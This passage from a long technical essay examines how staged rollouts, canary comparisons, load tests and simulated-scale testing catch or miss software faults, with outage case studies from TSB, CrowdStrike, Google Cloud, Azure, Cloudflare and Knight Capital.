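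The developers sped up the calculation, so that its running time grew with roughly the square of *N*. Soon afterwards they divided each machine into many virtual nodes, 256 by default. A cluster of 100 machines now counted as 25,600 nodes, and the flapping returned. They redesigned the calculation completely. About a year later the code was running it alongside the gossip processing, but the calculation locked a table that the gossip processing also needed. In large clusters it held the lock long enough to cause flapping again.

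These three bugs appeared when an existing cluster grew or shrank. A fourth came from a customer who was starting more than 500 nodes from scratch. In a new cluster, the nodes start with no information about each other, so the software runs a separate piece of code to build its table of which node holds what. The computation this takes grows with *MN*². Almost every node is new to the others, so *M* grows with *N* and the total again grows roughly as *N*³. Gradually growing an established cluster would not have run this code.

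In practice, gradual growth gave less protection than this suggests. The steps for reproducing the fault in the Apache Cassandra bug report *vnodes don't scale to hundreds of nodes* involve starting 256 or 512 new nodes one at a time. The first patch only switched off the detection of dead nodes during start-up, and according to Stuardo Moraga the fault reappeared when a cluster grew from 128 nodes to 256. A comment in the report says that when eBay tried to bring a second data centre online, nodes flapped, and staff had to take the new data centre out of service to stabilise the 32 nodes in the old one.

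For this fourth bug, a trial at intermediate size would have helped. Stuardo Moraga reports no flapping with 30 nodes, a few dozen cases with 128, and hundreds to thousands with 200 to 500. But the developers assigned to the bug had no cluster as large as the customer's and could not work out the processing load on paper. A mathematical analysis had indicated that the gossip scheme would scale well, but it left out the time needed to process a message. These difficulties led the Chicago group to build ScaleCheck, a tool that imitates a large cluster on one machine.

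### Outages that sustained themselves

Issue trackers mainly record defects in code, so they are a poor place to find metastable failures, which are self-sustaining overloads. Huang and colleagues instead searched incident reports for a temporary trigger, a loop that kept the overload going, and typical remedies such as turning away part of the traffic. They report 22 failures at 11 organisations in the abstract but 21 failures in the text and table. The extra one is probably a failure at Twitter, which they describe separately, using inside knowledge. Some of the 21 are uncertain because the company's report was too vague to establish that there was a loop.

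At least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon's cloud division have been attributed to metastable failures. Across all the organisations surveyed, outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted three days. About 45 percent of the triggers were unnoticed bugs or engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration. Surges in demand, which a staged rollout does not prevent, contributed to about 35 percent of the incidents.

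Twelve of these 21 outages took place at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Even a single server can fail in this way, so that share may partly reflect the unusually detailed reports these companies publish rather than the size of their systems.

### Failures during an upgrade

A staged rollout can also cause failures, because it makes old and new versions run side by side. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 123 failures that happen only during an upgrade. They searched the issue trackers of eight systems for the word "upgrade", picked reports at random, and discarded those about ordinary bugs in the new version. Two-thirds of the failures affected most or all users, compared with 24 percent in Yuan and colleagues' sample. Of the 112 that could be dated, 63 percent were found only after the new version's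 release.

None of these failures requires more than three nodes, and 57 percent require only one, so system size does not explain why testing missed them. Developers usually test one version at a time, and these faults occur only when two versions are involved.

Operators can upgrade a cluster by stopping every node and restarting them all with the new version, or by restarting the nodes in turn, which is called a rolling upgrade. Of the 123 failures, 57 percent can occur with either method, and the other 43 percent only in a rolling upgrade. On this count, a rolling upgrade can fail in more ways. But when the new version can't read the old version's files, the first node to restart will often crash, and the operator can stop before upgrading the rest.

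That advantage disappears if the upgraded node can harm the others. One new version of Cassandra changed the format of an identifier in its gossip messages. Nodes with the old version that received such a message tried to update their description of the database, couldn't read the identifier and got stuck. The whole cluster stopped working until the upgrade was complete. A single upgraded node, even one intended as a canary, was enough to start this failure, and a test with two nodes would have revealed it.

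Upgrades can also do damage that rollback can't repair. Most of the incompatibilities between versions involved stored data, not messages. In one HDFS upgrade, the new version read the old record of the file system correctly but failed to fill in one of its own tables. It later saved a new record without that table. When it next tried to load the record, it failed, and all the files were lost. An operator watching for errors after the upgrade would have seen none until that reload.

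In another HDFS upgrade, the last step ran on every storage node at once. When the operator finalized the upgrade, each node deleted its old files. If there were many, the deletion delayed the regular signals that show a node is alive. One user's master node lost contact with hundreds of storage nodes. Restarting the nodes one at a time did not prevent this, because the deletion came afterwards.

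Such faults are still common enough for researchers to find new ones. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates test data a new version is likely to mishandle. It found 15 unknown incompatibilities in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS, six of which crash the cluster. An older Cassandra bug shows why ordinary tests miss such faults. After an upgrade, a request for one row of a table could return two, but only if the row ended exactly at the boundary of a block in the index and the user had deleted the table's last column. A table with two rows is enough to reproduce the bug, and among thousands of customers' databases, at least one is likely to contain a table that meets both conditions.

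### Reproducing a failure and running into it

Yuan and colleagues counted the machines needed to repeat a failure that engineers already understood. Finding a failure before anyone understands it can take far more machines. Suppose a machine crashes once in 1,000 days on average, and a fault causes data loss if the crash happens during a one-minute daily task. The chance is 1 in 1.44 million per machine per day. A cluster of 4,000 machines would run into the fault after about a year on average. Three test machines would take about 1,300 years, and a 1 percent canary of 40 machines would take about 100 years. Once engineers know the cause, they can crash one machine during the task and see the failure within a minute.

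The number of nodes needed to reproduce a failure can also hide how its harm grows with the size of the system. In one of the Cassandra upgrade failures, every node that restarted with the new version made all the other nodes update their description of the database. Three nodes would produce six updates, which nobody would notice, while 1,000 nodes would produce about a million. The reported case produced millions, which flooded the network. Zhang and colleagues are right that two or three nodes are enough to show the mechanism, but a tester would have to know that six updates were too many.

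Allowing for these differences, the counts agree fairly well. One failure in 198 is 0.5 percent, though with a sample of that size the true share could be as high as about 3 percent. Gunawi and colleagues' 2 percent includes problems with load and data. If about a fifth of their cases depended on cluster size, as in Stuardo Moraga's collection, the share would be 0.4 percent. The close match is partly luck, since the systems and years differ, but judging by both figures, faults that require hundreds of machines seem to make up a small part of reported bugs.

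These surveys don't show that a new release has a small chance of failing at full size. To estimate that chance, researchers would need to know how many releases there were, including those that went well, and how many faults operators caught at an early stage. Issue trackers contain neither number. Zhang and colleagues note that a user who escapes an upgrade failure by returning to the old version may never report it. The collections of scalability faults can't supply a rate either, because researchers chose only scalability faults for them.

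Bug counts also give a fault that annoyed one customer the same weight as one that stopped a whole cloud service. Upgrade failures make up only 7 of Yuan and colleagues' 198 failures, or 3.5 percent, but a larger share of reported cloud outages. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 597 public reports on cloud outages in which 16 percent involved upgrades of software or hardware. They also found five reports on the blog where Microsoft described the most severe outages of its Azure cloud service, and three of the five involved failed software upgrades.

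## Controlled trials: canary comparisons and tests at simulated scale

Some companies that run canary releases have counted the faulty releases they stopped at an early stage, a number that issue trackers don't show. Engineers have also tried to create full-scale conditions before a release by redirecting or copying live traffic, or by simulating hundreds of machines on one.

### How a canary comparison runs

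The operator chooses which servers or users get the new version (the canary), which ones serve as the control group, what to measure and for how long. Both groups handle live traffic while monitoring software collects the same measurements from each. If the canary does clearly worse, the operator rolls it back or asks an engineer to investigate. Otherwise the operator gives the new version to a larger group and compares again.

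Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a release that fails 20 percent of requests. Suppose the service gets a million requests an hour, and engineers take an hour to notice the fault and roll back the release. 200,000 requests fail if every server has the new version, compared with 10,000, or 1 percent of the hour's requests, if the new version handles only 5 percent of traffic.

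The smaller release also makes the fault harder to see, because an overall error rate of 1 percent can look like an ordinary bad hour. Engineers therefore have to count errors separately for each version, which reveals a 20 percent error rate in the canary and almost no errors in the control. The measurements must also cover the right period. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the monitoring software reports errors per hour, the figure includes errors from before the canary began.

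In Google's example, the harm is proportional to the canary's share of traffic. This no longer holds if one bad request can cause others to fail. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release experiment at Meta that sent wrongly shaped data to a shared service for running AI models. The data stopped the service's workers (running copies of the program), and they could not handle requests again until they restarted. Suppose the 10,000 bad requests in Google's example had the same effect and were spread randomly across 1,000 workers. Nearly every worker would receive one within the hour, even though only 5 percent of traffic went through the canary. Meta now limits some experiments to a fixed subset of workers.

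### Why the comparison needs a control group

A fixed limit, such as an error rate below 1 percent, catches severe failures but can miss smaller ones, because normal error rates change with the time of day and the day of the week. If a release doubles the error rate from 0.2 to 0.4 percent during a quiet hour, it stays within the limit. Comparing it with a control group that handles the same kind of traffic at the same time reveals the doubling. Google's automatic service, which checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day, therefore tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, rather than whether it is healthy (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018, *Canary Analysis Service*).

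Comparing the whole system before and after a change has the same weakness as a fixed limit. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that such comparisons at Microsoft reliably detect only changes of about 10 percent or more, while a simultaneous control group can often reveal changes of less than 1 percent. In one trial, a new default view in Word for Android phones raised a measure of use by about 2.5 percent. The increase was obvious when two groups were compared in the same week, but daily variation would have hidden it if everyone had switched between one week and the next.

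The control should differ from the canary only in the version it runs. A newly started server has empty caches, so it may be slower than one that has run for days, even if both run the same version. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* therefore recommends starting fresh servers with the old version at the same time as the canary. It also recommends testing the procedure by giving both groups the same version, in which case any alarm is false.

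Comparing a canary with a control group can't reveal harm that affects both equally, as when they share an overloaded database. Google therefore advises engineers to check absolute limits as well, such as the response time promised to users.

### Size, duration and choice of metrics

Xia and colleagues give a standard approximation for the number of users each group needs:

*n* = 16*σ*² ÷ (*Δμ*)²

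Here *μ* and *σ* are the metric's average and standard deviation in the control group, and *Δ* is the relative change to detect. With this many users, the comparison has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level.

The same formula works for requests if they are independent. If 1 percent of requests normally fail, detecting a rise to 1.1 percent takes about 158,000 requests in each group. At a million requests an hour, a 1 percent canary would need about 16 hours to receive that many. Detecting a rise to 1.01 percent takes a hundred times as many requests, which would take more than two months. The release that fails 20 percent of requests would stand out after a few dozen requests.

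Microsoft aims to detect smaller changes as a new version of Office reaches more users. The first "ring" has at most several hundred employees, and engineers look for changes of 10 percent or more in measures such as crash rates. They can detect changes of about 3 percent among tens or hundreds of thousands of outside volunteers, and they aim to detect changes of 0.5 percent among the general public. Running a small trial for longer helps only modestly, because many of the same people come back. In the first Office ring, a second week added only about 20 percent more users and lowered the detectable change from 10 to about 8 percent.

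The canary also has to run at a busy time and for long enough. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour will usually miss them. Google's automatic service needs at least five minutes of data, while Davidovich and Chamley recommend at least 50 data points for each metric, which can take hours. A team that releases 20 times a day can't wait hours for each canary to finish before starting the next, and overlapping canaries make it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

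Adding metrics lets engineers detect more kinds of fault but also causes more false alarms. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen and choosing those closest to what users experience, such as failed requests and response times. Higher processor use, by contrast, may not affect users. Checking the results too often also causes false alarms. An engineer who uses a 5 percent significance level and checks ten times during a trial has about a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses canaries for AI agents that propose changes to themselves, recommends setting the criteria before deployment and using statistical methods designed for repeated checks.

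### How accurate the alarms are

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports the precision and recall of the system that Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, uses to stop bad rollouts. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real faults that set off an alarm.

Azure has more than 300 deployments a day, often several on the same machines, so a rise in faults can have many causes. Gandalf forecasts the normal number of each kind of fault from the past 30 days and looks for large deviations. It counts each fault on a machine as evidence against the components updated before the fault and in favour of those updated after it, giving the most weight to updates in the past hour. Gandalf then checks whether the fault occurs mainly on machines with the suspected update, so the machines still waiting for the update serve as a rough control group. If the damage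 is large enough, Gandalf stops the rollout.

From January to November 2018, Gandalf detected 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs, with a precision of 92.4 percent. Its published recall of 100 percent means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so it could have missed smaller faults.

Li and colleagues report the counts for the services that manage those machines. In more than 1,200 deployments, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 faults, a recall of about 95 percent. With so few cases, the true recall could be from about 83 to 99 percent. The published figure is 99.8 percent, which seems to include the harmless deployments as successes, since 1,198 out of 1,200 is 99.8 percent.

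Gandalf stopped 99.2 percent of the suspicious updates to customers' machines before they reached production. The early stages thus revealed nearly all the faults it could detect, though not always quickly. One network update crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after installation because it had not replaced the built-in software on one type of hardware. Gandalf's fast check covers only the first hour and would have missed these crashes, but a slower check covers 30 days. Another update passed every early stage and then failed in one region in France, where it was incompatible with another component. Gandalf stopped it after it had affected three customer subscriptions.

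People also have to believe an alarm. Azure's engineers dismissed one of Gandalf's warnings as unrelated to their update and investigated only when the same warning came at the next stage. Davidovič and Beyer report cases at Google in which staff ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. Google's system learns what is normal from past releases, so if an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, the system will eventually stop flagging it.

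Xia and colleagues reviewed hundreds of Office rollouts from 2018. In the two rings of employees, 35 percent of rollouts significantly changed a measure such as the crash rate, and 79 percent of these changes were visible within three days. In the two later rings, the share was still about 30 percent. Most of the later changes were smaller than 10 percent, so a test on a few hundred employees could hardly have detected them. Some may have been due to chance, because at the 1 percent significance level the researchers used, a rollout with no effect would still have an 18 percent chance of showing a significant change in at least one of 20 independent measures.

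### How many outages canaries prevent

Estimates of the total benefit come from the operators themselves. Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze, the navigation app, estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users, but they give no calculation. Davidovič and Beyer think Google's system has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They note that teams without it have noticeably more, though those teams may differ in other ways.

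A randomised trial could show how much damage canaries prevent. Google's engineers considered letting some releases go ahead despite a failed canary, but decided that the size of an outage depends on too many other things for the result to be clear. Instead they read reports of large outages that the canary system had missed and worked out which additional features would have caught them.

The newest evaluation, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026), reports that the false-positive rate of Meta's release checks fell from 12.1 to 2.7 percent in a year. Two senior engineers classified 500 randomly selected failures by hand and found that the reported rate was too low by only 0.5 percent. The improvement doesn't show how many faults the checks catch, because loosening every check would also reduce false alarms. KL and colleagues recognise this trade-off, and their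 tool lets engineers replay a proposed check on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, before using it.

There is less evidence for releases of AI models. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that few formal studies have examined canary comparisons of models when the data keep changing. A company may retrain a model because its users' behaviour has changed, but that behaviour can change again during the canary, and the new data may have corrupted the retrained model.

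### Interference in a marketplace

When the treated part of a system affects the rest, even a large and well-run comparison can give the wrong answer. Suppose a holiday rental website raises the price of a random half of its homes. Some guests who would have booked one of these homes choose a cheaper one from the other half. Bookings fall in the first group and rise in the second, so the difference between them exaggerates how much bookings would fall if every price rose.

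*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports an experiment that measured this effect on Airbnb. The researchers randomly divided the marketplace between two kinds of trial. One randomized individual listings, and the other randomized whole clusters of similar listings, so that homes competing for the same guests mostly got the same treatment. Comparing the results, the researchers estimated that interference accounted for 32.6 percent of the effect measured in the listing-level trial. If that trial had shown a 9 percent fall in bookings, for example, the corrected figure would be about 6 percent.

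The researchers treat the bias they found as a lower bound because some guests will still switch between clusters, so the cluster trial only approximates a full release. They also found weak evidence that the size or direction of the bias depends on whether a market is short of homes or of guests. If so, a correction from one season may not apply in another.

Interference made the effect look larger than it was in the Airbnb trial, but interference through a shared database makes the harm look smaller. An operator therefore can't correct for interference without knowing how the groups affect each other.

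Clusters reduce the bias but make the trial less precise, because listings in the same cluster tend to rise and fall together. If each cluster has *m* listings and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the trial needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many listings for the same precision. With 1,000 listings in a cluster and a correlation of only 0.01, it needs about 11 times as many.

For computer systems, a region with its own servers can serve as a cluster. The app update described earlier doubles the calls to a database that has room for only 50 percent more load. A 1 percent canary spread over all regions would barely raise the load on any database. If the operator instead gives the update to every user in a region with 1 percent of all users, that region's database gets twice its normal load and fails. Both trials give the update to the same number of people, but only the second reveals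 the fault, and the other 99 percent of users are unaffected. Azure's rollouts end similarly, moving from a lightly used region to a busier one and then to one region from each pair at a time.

A regional trial still leaves out whatever all the regions share, such as a worldwide login service. It also gives the operator only a few regions to compare. If one region's error rate rises during a trial, the cause may be a local holiday or a broken cable rather than the change being tested.

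### Load tests with live and copied traffic

Operators can also create heavy load without waiting for more users. If ten servers share the traffic equally, sending one of them three times its usual share shows how it would perform if total traffic tripled. The database behind the ten servers still gets its normal load. To test the database too, operators have to redirect users from other regions into one region. This puts real users at risk, as did a load test at Twitter that caused a metastable failure.

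Testing with artificial requests avoids experimenting on users but is less realistic. According to Google, such requests can exercise much of a program's code but reproduce few of the states it gets into, such as the contents of its caches after a day of real use. They can also be dangerous, since a test of a billing system might charge real customers.

Another method is to copy live requests to the new version and throw away its answers. The requests are realistic, but the two versions can affect each other. If they share a cache, the old version may already have stored the answer when the copy arrives, which would make the new version look faster than it is. Users also never see the new version's answers, so the test can't show whether a slow answer would make them try again.

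Nadgowda and colleagues describe how Meta replays recorded requests through a candidate version of its recommendation system. The candidate sends some of its own requests to live services, which makes the test more realistic than one with dummy services. Replay exposed a fault in a ranking service that earlier tests had missed. When a request timed out, the service cancelled it but left one task running, and the worker crashed if that task then used memory the service had already released. This happened only if the request timed out while the task was running. Replay changed the timing enough that requests repeatedly timed out during that interval.

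The crashes occurred in a shared service, so the test caused damage. Meta now sends much of its replayed traffic to separate copies of the ranking service. These copies handle billions of requests a day with less than 1 percent of the live service's capacity. In 90 days, their workers stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the live service's workers.

Meta can't copy every service this way. Some rely on huge, constantly changing data stores, and a copy that fell behind would give different answers for reasons unrelated to the new version. Others need too many expensive AI chips to duplicate. Even billions of replayed requests are few compared with what the live system handles, so replaying them doesn't test the new version at full scale.

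### Imitating 512 machines on one

None of these load tests adds machines to the system, so they can't show what happens when a cluster grows from 50 nodes to 500. *ScaleCheck*, by Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, presents a tool that uses one 16-core computer to find faults that appear as a cluster grows.

ScaleCheck first looks for code that could become slow in a large cluster. It adds nodes one at a time, up to about 30, and records which lists in memory grow. It then searches the program for loops that go through those lists, especially nested loops. In Cassandra, the database whose nodes marked one another dead, it found 131 such loops among more than 1,500. A developer then writes tests that run the suspicious loops.

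The next problem is fitting hundreds of nodes on one computer. When the researchers ran many separate copies of Cassandra, the timing became unreliable beyond about 50 nodes. Running all the nodes as one program with shared queues raised the limit to about 130. But the nodes still competed for the computer's 16 cores, which produced false symptoms. A real 256-node cluster had about 2,000 cases of a node wrongly declaring another dead, while the single-computer version had 21,000.

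To correct this, the researchers ran the slow calculations once, recording each answer and how long it took. In later runs, a node that reached one of these calculations waited for the recorded time and then used the recorded answer. Waiting took almost no processor time, so 512 nodes fitted on the computer. The number of false deaths was close to the number in real clusters. For this bug, the recording run took two hours and each later run took 15 minutes.

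With ScaleCheck, Stuardo and colleagues reproduced ten known faults in four systems and found four new ones. One was in a recent version of Cassandra, where removing one node from a cluster of 512 caused live nodes to be wrongly declared dead almost 100,000 times. Cassandra's developers advised waiting two minutes between changes, which means that adding 100 nodes takes more than three hours. The other three faults were in the storage system HDFS. One of them could freeze the master node for more than 40 seconds in a cluster of at least 512 nodes. It had affected a customer, and HDFS developers had been looking for it for four weeks.

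ScaleCheck depends on developers to write the tests, and the researchers had covered only 44 percent of the suspicious loops in Cassandra and 69 percent in HDFS. It replaces the network with a simple substitute, so it can't reveal network congestion. Some real clusters are also much larger, with up to 4,500 nodes at Yahoo. And ScaleCheck simulates a large number of machines, but not a large number of requests or amount of data. In Stuardo Moraga's collection of 350 scalability faults, 75 percent depended on requests or data and only 21 percent on the size of the cluster.

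## Outage reports from software: single cutovers and staged rollouts that failed

After a major outage, the operator often publishes an account of the cause, and sometimes a regulator or law firm also investigates. These reports show how a fault got past the tests and comparisons that companies run on their releases. In several of them, a staged rollout went exactly as planned before the whole service failed.

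### TSB Bank, April 2018

The British bank TSB used to run on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB prepared to move to Proteo4UK, a British version of Sabadell's banking software. Sabis, a Sabadell subsidiary, was to build and run the new platform. Computer Weekly reports that TSB had been paying Lloyds several hundred million pounds a year and expected the move to save it £160 million a year. The project involved five million customer records, over 70 suppliers and more than 1,400 people, according to ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* (2019).

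TSB moved some functions early, including cash machines, card payments and the mobile app, then moved most of its customers' accounts in one step over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, calls this a "predominantly single migration event" and notes that no major British bank had tried a migration of this scale and complexity before. Up to 1.9 million customers then couldn't bank online, some of them for several weeks, and fraud attacks surged. Compensation, fraud losses and other expenses came to £330 million.

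The law firm Slaughter and May (2019) investigated the migration for TSB. Computer Weekly quotes its conclusion that the platform "was not ready to support TSB's full customer base" and that Sabis was not ready to operate it. Sabis had also tested only one of the two new data centres. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes a board member who complained that, if so, Sabis had hidden this decision from the board. TSB's chairman, Richard Meddings, thought the investigators had not given the full picture of the migration.

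TSB could have tested the second data centre without moving any customers. Moving 50,000 customers first, 1 percent of the total, would have given some idea of whether Sabis could operate the platform and whether ordinary accounts worked on it. But a platform that can't support five million customers may run well with 50,000, so TSB would have needed several larger steps too. Until the last step, it would have had to run two banking systems and keep paying Lloyds. Each month of delay would have cost about £13 million in lost savings, so the failed weekend cost as much as two years of delay. That comparison leaves out the work of keeping the two systems consistent, which could have been considerable.

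### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches for attacks on Windows computers. The company regularly sends it small content files that tell it what to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released one to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company relied on tests it had done in March. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but more than eight million devices crashed.

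According to The Hacker News (2024), the most prominent cause was a mismatch involving the 21 inputs that a new type of content used. When the program loaded the file, it tried to access memory outside the permitted range, which crashed both the program and Windows.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but could not restore those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later. That was close to a full recovery, since the number online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

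A canary would have helped more obviously here than in any of the other cases. The crash depended only on loading the file, not on heavy load or the number of machines. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one in a thousand of those eight million devices and waited a few minutes, about 8,000 would have crashed. Security companies distribute such files quickly because attackers move quickly, but this one only collected data and could probably have waited an hour. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company later added deployment layers and acceptance checks for content files, and automated tests for every existing type of content.

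### Google Cloud, June 2025

A program called Service Control checks every request to Google's cloud services against the customer's permissions and usage quotas. On 29 May 2025, engineers added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report on what followed.

The new code ran only if a policy required the new check, and no policy did during the rollout. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with some blank fields went into the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control tried to use a missing value and crashed. Every time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

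Google's engineers had included an off switch in the original release. They found the cause within 10 minutes and had applied the switch everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. The program did not make restarting copies wait for random and increasing intervals. Engineers had to slow the restarts down, and one region, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. A rehearsal of the off switch in a small region might well have gone smoothly, because the overload depended on the region's size.

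The outage also disabled the page where Google announces outages, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud lost it too.

Google concludes that a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects and regions at a time, would have let engineers catch the fault before it reached customers. A flag helps only if somebody tries the code with a realistic policy while few regions have it switched on. If the engineers had finished turning the flag on everywhere before 12 June, they would have seen nothing wrong, because no policy would have used the new check in those two weeks. The blank fields would still have crashed every region.

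Google also promised to spread such data gradually, with time to detect problems, which would have worked in either order. It said Service Control would in future let requests through if one of its checks failed, and that programs would wait for random intervals when restarting.

### Azure Front Door, October 2025

Azure Front Door is a worldwide network of sites through which Microsoft delivers its own web services and those of its customers. One part of the system prepares configuration data and sends it to the sites, where another part uses it to direct traffic. Microsoft describes two failures in October 2025 in which incompatible data triggered a hidden bug at the sites.

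On 9 October, the protection system blocked the bad data at first, but a manual override let it through to the next stage. Availability fell by about 6 percent in Europe and about 16 percent in Africa, the regions most affected. The staging had worked until people overrode it, and engineers at Azure and Google have also overridden canary alarms.

On 29 October, two versions of the configuration software handled a series of changes and together produced incompatible data. The changes passed every health check without anyone overriding a safeguard, because the faulty processing happened separately and the sites crashed only after the checks had finished. According to InfoQ (2025), the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live, the Azure management portal, and thousands of customers' websites.

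A small first step could have revealed this fault if Microsoft had waited longer before the next one. Suppose a configuration starts at 0.1 percent of sites, reaches ten times as many every five minutes, and crashes each site ten minutes after it arrives. When the first sites crash, 10 percent have the configuration. Even if engineers stop the rollout then, the other sites that have it will crash over the next ten minutes unless the engineers remove it in time. The wait between steps therefore has to be longer than the delay before the crash, which engineers don't know in advance. For the Azure network update described earlier, it was as long as 72 hours.

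Microsoft has since fixed the way configurations spread. It also expects the sites to recover from a typical crash in under a second, which reduces the harm from a fault that the checks miss.

### Cloudflare, November 2025 to February 2026

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or "features", that it uses for scoring. A database query builds a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare used to send each one to its entire network so that it could react quickly to new kinds of attack.

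On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers were changing access permissions on a database cluster, one part at a time. On the updated parts, a query used to build a bot-detection file returned extra rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features, but now it listed more than the 200 that servers had set aside memory for. The newest version of Cloudflare's traffic software stopped running, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but scored every request as zero, so customers who blocked bots may have blocked many real visitors. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

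Making the database change gradually gave almost no protection, because a single bad file goes to the whole network. If the query runs on a random part of the cluster each time, and 10 percent of the cluster has the change, each file has a 10 percent chance of being bad. The query builds 12 files an hour, so the chance of at least one bad file in an hour is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent.

Staging also made the cause harder to find. A good file often replaced a bad one after five minutes, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers did not expect an internal error to behave this way and at first suspected an attack. If they had changed the permissions everywhere at once, every file would have been bad, and they might have connected the failures to the change sooner.

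The next outage, on 5 December, followed a problem that a staged rollout had caught. Cloudflare was gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall examines, to protect customers from a newly published vulnerability, when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool, so they switched it off using a system that changes every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers had disabled misbehaving rules this way several times before, but never a rule of this type. Switching off the tool exposed an error that had been in the older software for years. Websites accounting for 28 percent of Cloudflare's traffic were down for about 25 minutes. Switching the tool off on a few servers first would have revealed the error.

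Cloudflare responded with a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it prioritised above all its other work (Cloudflare, 2025). Part of the programme then caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to replace a risky manual job with an automatic one. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks. The new task was supposed to delete the blocks that customers no longer wanted. But its request to the database left a value empty, so the database returned every block, and the task started deleting them all.

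The task withdrew 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes. At that speed it would have finished the list in a little over three hours. It didn't check the effects before continuing. The other customers kept their service because the task was slow and an engineer stopped it. Engineers began investigating 17 minutes after the start because one of Cloudflare's own websites was failing. Stopping the task did not restore what it had already deleted. About 800 blocks were back by around 20:20, and the last 300 or so took until 23:03 because the task had also removed their settings from Cloudflare's servers.

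Cloudflare finished the programme in spring 2026. Most internal configuration changes now roll out gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Under that rule, November's oversized file would have done little harm even if it had reached every server at once, because bot scores based on a slightly older file would have been good enough for a few hours.

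### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. A software deployment that missed one server cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's routing program divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm was adding a function for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. To mark the orders that needed it, engineers reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. On any server without the new code, the flag would still activate Power Peg.

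Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders when their total reached the size of the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, then moved the code that counted the shares in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. As a result, the eighth server kept sending orders without limit on 1 August. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

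The rollback made the problem worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but orders with the flag kept arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

The fault was unlikely to show up between 27 July and 1 August, because the exchange's programme had not started and customers had no reason to send such orders. A single test order to a randomly chosen server would probably not have revealed it either, because seven of the eight servers would have handled the order correctly. An engineer would have had to test all eight or compare the code on them. The regulator thought a simple check by a second person could have prevented the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

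### Microsoft 365, November 2026

In July 2026, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that carry traffic to its email and office services. According to Microsoft's preliminary account, reported in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Microsoft rolled the update out over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November it caused an outage of about 24 hours.

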